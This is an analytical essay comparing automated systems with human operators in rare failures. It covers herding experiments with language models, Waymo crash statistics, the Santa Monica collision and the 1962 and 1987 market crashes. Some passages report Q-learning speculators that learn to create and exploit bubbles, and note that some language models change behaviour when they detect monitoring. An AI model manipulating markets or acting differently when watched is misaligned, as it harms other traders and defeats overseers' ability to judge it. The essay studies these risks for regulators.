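When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions. The models' average expected profit in the uncertain version rose from 3.80 to 14.95 per decision. A trading firm would have a strong reason to adjust its models in the same way, so the low rate of herding seen without this information might not persist in commercial use.

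The models' use of their signals also depended on the signals' colours. When green meant good news and red meant bad, they followed their signals in 98.5% of decisions. When the colours were swapped, this fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions they did the opposite of what the signal implied, even though the instructions explained the colours each time.

### Speculators that plan ahead

The fund's investors lost by acting together, but research by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji suggests that learning programs can coordinate for profit at other traders' expense. In their first simulation, Q-learning speculators with information about an asset's value traded less aggressively than competitors normally would. This raised their profits but made the market less liquid and prices less informative.

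When prices contained little random noise, the programs avoided aggressive trading because they had learned that it would provoke a response from the others. When there was a lot of noise, they avoided it because it had produced a few bad results. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". The learning bias resembles the hot stove effect, except that the programs gained from it.

The second simulation added planning, so the programs could anticipate how their trades would change later prices. The market also included trend followers, who buy after a price rises and sell after it falls. In an invented example, good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $105. The speculators buy at an average of $106 and push the price to $108. Trend followers then drive it to $114. The speculators sell to them at an average of $111, making $5 a share, and the price falls back to $105.

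*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two reasons why rival speculators find it hard to sustain a joint strategy of creating and exploiting bubbles. Once the price is far too high, each speculator wants to sell before the others. And if one abandons the strategy before a large bubble has formed, the others have few ways to punish it. The learning programs overcame both obstacles without communicating, by learning rules that responded to price movements. When trend following was strong, they settled on creating bubbles and exploiting them, which made prices much less stable.

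Navinder Sarao's orders counted as spoofing only if he intended to cancel them. Goldstein argues that regulators who look for intent or communication would miss programs that learn to manipulate markets. The argument is sound within limits, but the result depends on there being enough trend followers to exploit, and on those traders not learning from their losses.

### Similar models and joint selling

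Traders can sell together without copying one another. If many firms use the same model, the same training data or the same news feed, their programs may reach the same decision independently. Hansen and Lee deliberately left this out of their study, so their finding that models rarely herd is little evidence that similar models won't sell together.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) used a game-theoretic model to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe because firms share data, react quickly and have more reason to sell when others are selling. In a July 2026 article, *The IMF says stronger oversight, better data, and deeper coordination are needed*, Tobias Adrian expects future flash crashes to come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information. He cites IMF analysis that some AI-based funds change their holdings much faster than traditional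 ones. That analysis shows that these funds could sell quickly, but not that they would all sell at once.

Firms do not need identical models for this to matter. Suppose each of 100 funds has a 10% chance of selling on a given day, so that ten sell on average. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two funds' decisions, the usual variation in the number that sell (its standard deviation) is:

√[100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 + 99*ρ*)]

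| Correlation between funds | Average number selling | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 17 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the variation. Averages don't show the danger of a shared cause, such as the power cut that affected robotaxis in San Francisco.

The 30 copies of R1 had identical instructions and still disagreed, which is evidence against the simplest version of this worry. But they disagreed only when the payoffs did not determine the best choice. When the fund was clearly weak, all 30 redeemed, which was the right decision for each of them and what sensible people would have done too. A shared mistake would be more dangerous, because if a piece of news misled a model as the swapped colours did, every firm using that model would be exposed to the same error at the same time.

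Models can also conform when they have little other information. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes an experiment with groups of 50 or more agents. Each agent saw only a list of the others' opinions, represented by random letters, before choosing its own. When the agents used GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, they all eventually agreed. This may be closer to a real market than the herding experiment. The economist Haoyang Liu observes in *AI and Financial Stability* that almost everything an AI knows is public, so it is unclear what its private signal would be.

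One possible counterweight is traders' awareness that others rely on the same AI advice. *AI Information Cascades*, a theoretical study, argues that traders who know this learn less from a run of identical trades, since the trades may all repeat one forecast. They may then give more weight to their own information. But they would need to know how widely others use the same model, which is hard to find out.

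On balance, the experiments weaken the claim that language models naturally follow the herd, but they leave the case for correlated selling largely intact. The most important question is whether herding among AI agents increases when markets are under stress, and according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet examined it.

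### From small simulations to real markets

Hansen and Lee stress that they were not trying to model a realistic market. Goldstein, who is more confident, argues that people may behave differently in a laboratory but algorithms do not, so simulation results are quite credible for real markets.

That argument answers only one objection. A Q-learning program cannot tell that it is in an experiment, but it learns from whatever market the researchers build and would learn something else in a different one. In the fund simulation, changing how much investors recover after a default was enough to remove the programs' worst behavior. The argument is also weaker for language models, since Brunnermeier cites tests in which some changed their behavior when they detected signs of being monitored.

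The simulations also leave out much of what limits a real trading program. The fund has no managers who could suspend withdrawals, and its investors have no risk limits or supervisors. All the investors in each run are the same kind, whereas real markets mix people with many kinds of programs. The human data are also old, since the London experiment took place before 2009. The language models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may take earlier trades into account without being told to.

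Simulations are better at showing that something can happen than at showing how often it will. The hot stove effect is the most likely of these results to carry over to real markets, because it follows mathematically from learning from recent payoffs and then no longer testing the alternative. We don't know how many real programs learn this way. The results for language models are harder to generalise, because they changed with the model and the wording. Brunnermeier therefore recommends using such simulations as stress tests to explore what might go wrong, not as forecasts.

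Regulators could make those tests more realistic if they knew which programs firms use. Anand and colleagues want firms to disclose the types of AI they deploy and how they train them, and Adrian wants better data on shared models and providers. Regulators would need more than a list of suppliers, because two firms can use the same language model with different instructions, or different models trained on the same price history. They could measure directly how many of the firms' own programs sell by giving them all the same simulated shock.

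## How human drivers and traders fail in rare events

On ordinary city streets, Waymo's robotaxis crash much less often than human drivers. Researchers know far less about how people and programs compare in rare events, because average crash rates mostly reflect ordinary crashes. Some direct evidence comes from financial markets, where people caused severe market crashes before programs did most of the trading.

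### Crash rates on city streets

The main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's own researchers did the study and built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. Intersection collisions between vehicles that injured someone were 96% less frequent than in the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85% less frequent, but the interval runs from 39% to 99% because there were so few of them.

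A newer study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas. It left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund.

Robotaxi companies had to report even a scratch, while American drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported to the police. To make the counts comparable, Teoh and colleagues read 736 incident reports from all the companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. Those 64 amount to 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

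| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by people's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Hitting the car ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

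The overall reduction of 68% is well established. The abstract also reports that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often, but the interval for that estimate includes 1, so the difference could be chance. There were only three crashes with cyclists, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement of which incidents count as reportable crashes, but errors in that judgement are unlikely to reverse it. They counted 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents and rejected the other 308. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so the researchers would have had to reject about 139 incidents by mistake for its rate to match people's. Across all companies, the police were involved in 16% of the rejected incidents. If the same share applied to Waymo and all of those incidents should have counted, its rate would still be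 44% below people's.

None of the crashes was fatal, but that is much weaker evidence. Human drivers would average about 1.1 involvements in fatal crashes over 50 million miles, so a fleet just as deadly would have had none about a third of the time.

### What the comparison leaves out

Comparing crash rates is fair only if the two groups drive in similar conditions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) stresses that comparisons of crashes per mile still depend on geography, conditions and how researchers build the benchmark. In the insurers' study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of people's. Waymo probably did more of its driving on slow streets, but nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for it. Results also varied by city, with Waymo's crash rate 76% lower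 than people's in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that across all companies with driverless cars, someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious crashes, against 66% of comparable human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Avoiding injuries because a car is empty is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

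Another objection is that Waymo's cars are new, while many people drive old ones. Insurance data address this fairly well. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles, also published by Waymo, in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent cars with modern safety aids.

The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh said that robotaxis don't get drunk or distracted and have never run off the road into trees. People fail in these ways even in ordinary conditions. A driver can fall asleep on an empty road in good weather. A machine that merely avoids these failures will have an excellent average record, even if it behaves badly in a blackout.

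Most of the fleet failures described earlier would not appear in these figures, because a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes or drives through a closed lane without hitting anybody has not crashed. The insurers' data also end in 2024, before the San Francisco power cut and Waymo's freeway service.

Human drivers can also fail together. On 11 December 1990, 99 vehicles collided in fog on Interstate 75 near Calhoun, Tennessee, and 12 people died, according to the NTSB. Drivers who did not slow down in the fog could not stop for the wreckage ahead, and each new collision added to it.

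### Dawn, dusk and turns

An average can also hide conditions in which automated cars do worse. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, looked for such conditions in 548 Californian crashes involving cars with automated driving systems. They matched each crash with five involving human-driven cars, at or near the same place and at a similar time and day of the week. They calculated odds ratios, which are above 1 for features more common in the automated cars' crashes.

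| Feature of the crash | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42 to 2.78 |
| Rear-end collision | 0.46 | 0.32 to 0.66 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.58 |
| Front of one vehicle hits another's side | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Running off the road | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.05 |

The abstract describes automated cars' crashes at dawn or dusk as 5.25 times more frequent than people's. The method cannot show this, because it compares crashes with other crashes and takes no account of miles driven. Suppose that over the same distance people have 100 crashes, five of them at dusk, and automated cars have 20, four of them at dusk. The odds ratio is:

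(4/16) / (5/95) = 4.75

Yet the automated cars had fewer crashes at dusk than people did.

The dusk result has another weakness. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched crashes by time of day, so the light should have been similar within most matched groups, and the ratio depends on the few where it differed. In their full data, which also cover cars with driver assistance, dawn and dusk account for 3.5% of the automated group's crashes and 4.9% of people's. The dusk result is thin evidence for their suggestion that low sun and quickly changing light confuse cameras, though they may well be right.

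Jang's newer data seem to contradict the turning result. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Jang does not consider the two findings comparable because the earlier study counts every kind of turn. A language model classified Jang's crashes from the companies' descriptions, and its labels matched the structured records only 74% of the time. When Jang used the vehicles' recorded movements instead of these labels, the finding held in ten of twelve versions of this check, but in only one of those ten when crashes with unclear movements were also counted.

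The rear-end result is more reliable because Jang based it on the structured records. Driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead in about 12 serious rear-end crashes for every 100 in which another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

In Abdel-Aty and Ding's data, roughly 1.4% of fully automated cars' crashes happened near a work zone or an earlier traffic incident, close to the 1.3% for human drivers. The share was about 5% for all automated cars combined, but that group includes cars with driver assistance, whose share was about 7.5 percentage points higher than that of fully automated cars. The data stop in 2023, so they include none of the robotaxis that later drove into closed freeway lanes.

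### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near her school in Santa Monica, California, and ran between that car and a large SUV into the path of an empty Waymo robotaxi. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, having left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. It braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. The robotaxi stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane until a remote worker directed it to the kerb, whereas Cruise's car in San Francisco had moved off without waiting for human direction.

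Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Waymo's NIEON model represents a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers fitted the model to the response times of real drivers who were watching the road when something surprising happened. People respond faster when a danger develops suddenly than when it builds up gradually, so the model uses a straight line to relate response time to how long the danger takes to develop. Moving the line up represents slower drivers, and moving it down represents faster ones. In its safety tests, Waymo uses a stricter setting for pedestrians and cyclists than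 for vehicles.

The model can estimate what quick braking achieved once the girl was visible. It covers only the response to a conflict that somebody else has started, so it cannot show whether an attentive driver would have been travelling at 17 mph. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, considers this the crucial gap. Other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars were nearby, and a careful driver would have slowed down before any child ran out.

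The two speeds Waymo published are enough to estimate how much earlier caution would have mattered. Braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed. The robotaxi lost 17² − 6² = 253, and the model's driver lost only 17² − 14² = 93. The missing 160 comes from braking later, and it shrinks in proportion to the approach speed. If *v* is that speed in miles per hour and the girl appears at the same distance, the impact speeds are:

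robotaxi: √(*v*² − 253)

attentive person: √(*v*² − 253 + 160*v*/17)

| Approach speed (mph) | Robotaxi's impact speed | Attentive person's impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 6 | 14 |
| 15 | Stops short | 11 |
| 12 | Stops short | 2 |
| 11 | Stops short | Stops short |

These figures assume that the robotaxi and the human driver brake equally hard, and they ignore the girl's movement. Even so, the robotaxi would probably have stopped in time at 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier. A person approaching at 11 mph would have done better than the robotaxi did at 17 mph, despite reacting more slowly.

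Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* sets out three standards here: the average driver, the always attentive driver, and the careful and competent driver who adjusts to the surroundings. Waymo's car probably reacted to the girl better than the first two would have, but it may have failed the third standard. Many human drivers would fail it too, since a parent late for work may pass a school at 25 mph. But the third standard matters most in rare events, because meeting it requires preparing for a danger that is not yet visible.

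Outsiders lack the evidence to settle the case. Missy Cummings told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that Waymo should release its video, which would help show what the girl was doing before she emerged. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, and the NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary findings in March.

### May 1962: a crash without trading programs

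On Monday 28 May 1962, the Dow Jones index fell by 5.7%. People did all the trading. Investors telephoned their brokers, and people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange matched the orders. The ticker tape, which printed the latest prices for the rest of the country, ran more than an hour late, so investors decided whether to sell without knowing the current price. The market rose again the next day.

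The SEC's *The Market Break of May 1962* (1963) could not attribute the fall to any single cause. It described a downward spiral in which rational decisions, emotion and the market's own mechanisms all played a part. Late price reports may have contributed to a similar spiral in the flash crash of 2010, when some traders could not tell which prices were old.

Each share had a specialist, a dealer required to steady its price by buying when others would not. Few had enough money to buy for long, and some lost their nerve. According to Time's *Wall Street* (1963), one testified, "Specialists are like all people. They get frightened." The SEC wanted specialists to hold more capital and to buy when prices were dropping.

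Other people on the floor made the movement worse on purpose or for profit. Short sellers, who sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back more cheaply, accounted for more than 16% of that Monday's sales in U.S. Steel and in the retailer Korvette. The SEC's study concluded that floor traders, exchange members who traded for themselves, also sped up price swings by buying on rises and selling on falls. According to Time, the floor traders replied that they put money into the market at critical moments. High-frequency traders faced the same accusation half a century later and gave much the same defence.

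The 1962 crash shows that feedback loops, late data and the withdrawal of market makers can occur without automation. But it was slower, taking most of a trading day, whereas the final 1.7% of the E-Mini's fall in 2010 took about 15 seconds.

### October 1987: people following a selling rule

On 19 October 1987, the Dow fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage loss. Portfolio insurance, a partly automated trading strategy, contributed to the fall. Computers worked out how much to sell, and people decided when to send the orders.

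The strategy was meant to keep a fund above a minimum value by selling shares as their prices fell. In a simplified version, a fund with $100 million sets a floor of $80 million and always holds shares worth three times the amount by which its value exceeds the floor. It therefore starts with $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash.

| Event | Value of shares | Value of fund | Shares the rule allows | Sale |
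|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $60 million | $100 million | $60 million | None |
| Shares fall 10% | $54 million | $94 million | $42 million | $12 million |
| Shares fall 10% again | $37.8 million | $89.8 million | $29.4 million | $8.4 million |

The rule protects one fund well if others are willing to buy. When many funds follow it, one fund's sales lower the price and cause the next fund to sell, much as the forced sales of cryptocurrency did in 2025.

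The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, found that portfolio insurers sold less than $4 billion of shares as prices fell sharply from the Wednesday to the Friday before the crash, although their models called for sales of at least $12 billion. The delay could have given the market time to recover, but other traders knew that more sales were coming. On Monday, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, and three of them sold just under $2 billion of shares directly on the New York exchange.

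Total sales on that exchange were just under $21 billion, so other sellers accounted for more than 90%. But the direct share understates the rule's effect. According to a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1988), the task force found that the insurers and a few mutual funds encouraged a small number of aggressive institutions to sell as well. Those institutions made the crash worse because they understood the situation well enough to work out what the rule would require next and sell first.

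The prospect of further selling also kept buyers away and discouraged dealers from risking their own money. Some market makers in shares traded outside the main exchanges withdrew formally, while others stopped answering their phones. Not answering had the same effect on the order book as a program cancelling its offers.

The economist Robert Shiller surveyed hundreds of investors within days of the crash. They mostly attributed their decisions to the fall in prices rather than to any particular news. Surveys taken after a shock can be unreliable, because people look for a respectable explanation of what they did. But investors had little reason to invent this explanation, because it amounts to admitting that they followed the crowd.

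### The person who waits to take over

Many automated systems rely on a person to handle whatever the software cannot. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why this works badly. Designers regard people as unreliable, so they automate the easy tasks, but they leave people the hardest ones because they could not work out how to automate them.

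A person who supervises an automated system also gets less practice than before. Physical skills fade without use, and knowledge is harder to recall when it is rarely used. An experienced operator may cope for years on skills learned before automation, but the next generation will never have learned them. People are also poor at watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Uber's operator in Tempe, who was watching a television show on her phone, was an extreme case of this predictable problem.

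Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Simulators help, but engineers cannot simulate a fault nobody has thought of. She therefore recommended teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses to known faults.

In *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Dixit, Chand and Nair found from Californian test reports that professional test drivers took control an average of 0.83 seconds after the automation disengaged. The drivers reacted more slowly as they covered more miles, perhaps because they had come to trust the system.

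Ordinary people take longer to resume control when nothing seems urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take over in calm conditions. When they had nothing else to do, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, enough time for a car at that speed to travel about 60 to 800 metres. Drivers who had been reading were typically slower.

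The two results conflict less than they seem to, because test drivers are paid to watch the road, while the drivers in the simulator were free to take their time. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues reviewed 129 studies and found that people take over faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they are holding a device. People were also faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment, which supports Bainbridge's point about practice. None of these times measures how well people drive afterwards, and a driver can grab the wheel long before understanding what is wrong.

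Practice may also help explain why human dealers steadied the Swiss franc in 2015. They traded every day rather than waiting for a program to fail. If programs take over most routine trading, fewer dealers will have the experience to do the same in the next shock. Knight Capital's engineers in 2012 were more like Bainbridge's operators because they had to diagnose a fault they had never seen while the firm lost about $10 million a minute.

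### Varied mistakes and copied ones

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that people have an advantage even when they make as many mistakes as machines. One soldier who misreads a situation may fire on the wrong target, but another soldier in the same position might not. Copies of a program that receive the same input will all make the same mistake and keep making it until somebody intervenes. The damage depends on how much harm each copy can do and how long it takes somebody to stop them.

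The argument can hold even if the average number of mistakes is the same, because mistakes made together cause larger swings, as in the earlier example of 100 funds. Suppose 1,000 traders each have a 10% chance of selling in a panic on a given day. If they are copies of one program, they all sell on the same day.

When people herd, they act more alike than independent people but less alike than identical programs. Suppose only 4% of people would sell on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth a frightening fall in prices raises this to 64%.

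| Group of 1,000 | Average number selling | Number selling on the worst day in ten | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent people | 100 | About 115 | 9 |
| People who share a fright | 100 | About 640 | 180 |
| Identical programs | 100 | 1,000 | 300 |

In this example, people who react to the same event behave much more like identical programs than like independent people. The crashes of 1962 and 1987 suggest that investors can behave this way, so Scharre's contrast is too sharp for markets. Portfolio insurance also shows that people can copy a rule from one another without copying code.

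In the herding experiment, by contrast, finance professionals followed the crowd against their own information in only about one decision in twenty. But in the experiment they had no debts, frightened clients or ruined colleagues, and a market maker set prices by a known rule. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of how traders behave when the market falls by a fifth in a day.

Scharre's argument works better for driving, because drivers usually decide without watching thousands of others. A confusing sign will mislead only some drivers, while a fault in Waymo's software can affect every Waymo car that encounters the sign. Human drivers can still fail together when they follow one another or share a habit. In the Tennessee fog, many drivers kept going too fast, and in Austin, five human drivers passed the same stopped school bus that the robotaxi did.

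Copies of a program do not always act alike either, because they rarely receive the same input. During the blackout, some Waymo cars crossed thousands of dark intersections while others of the same model stood still. Because the copies share a program, engineers can also correct a fault in all of them within days, whereas investors panicked in 1987 even though they had the record of 1962.
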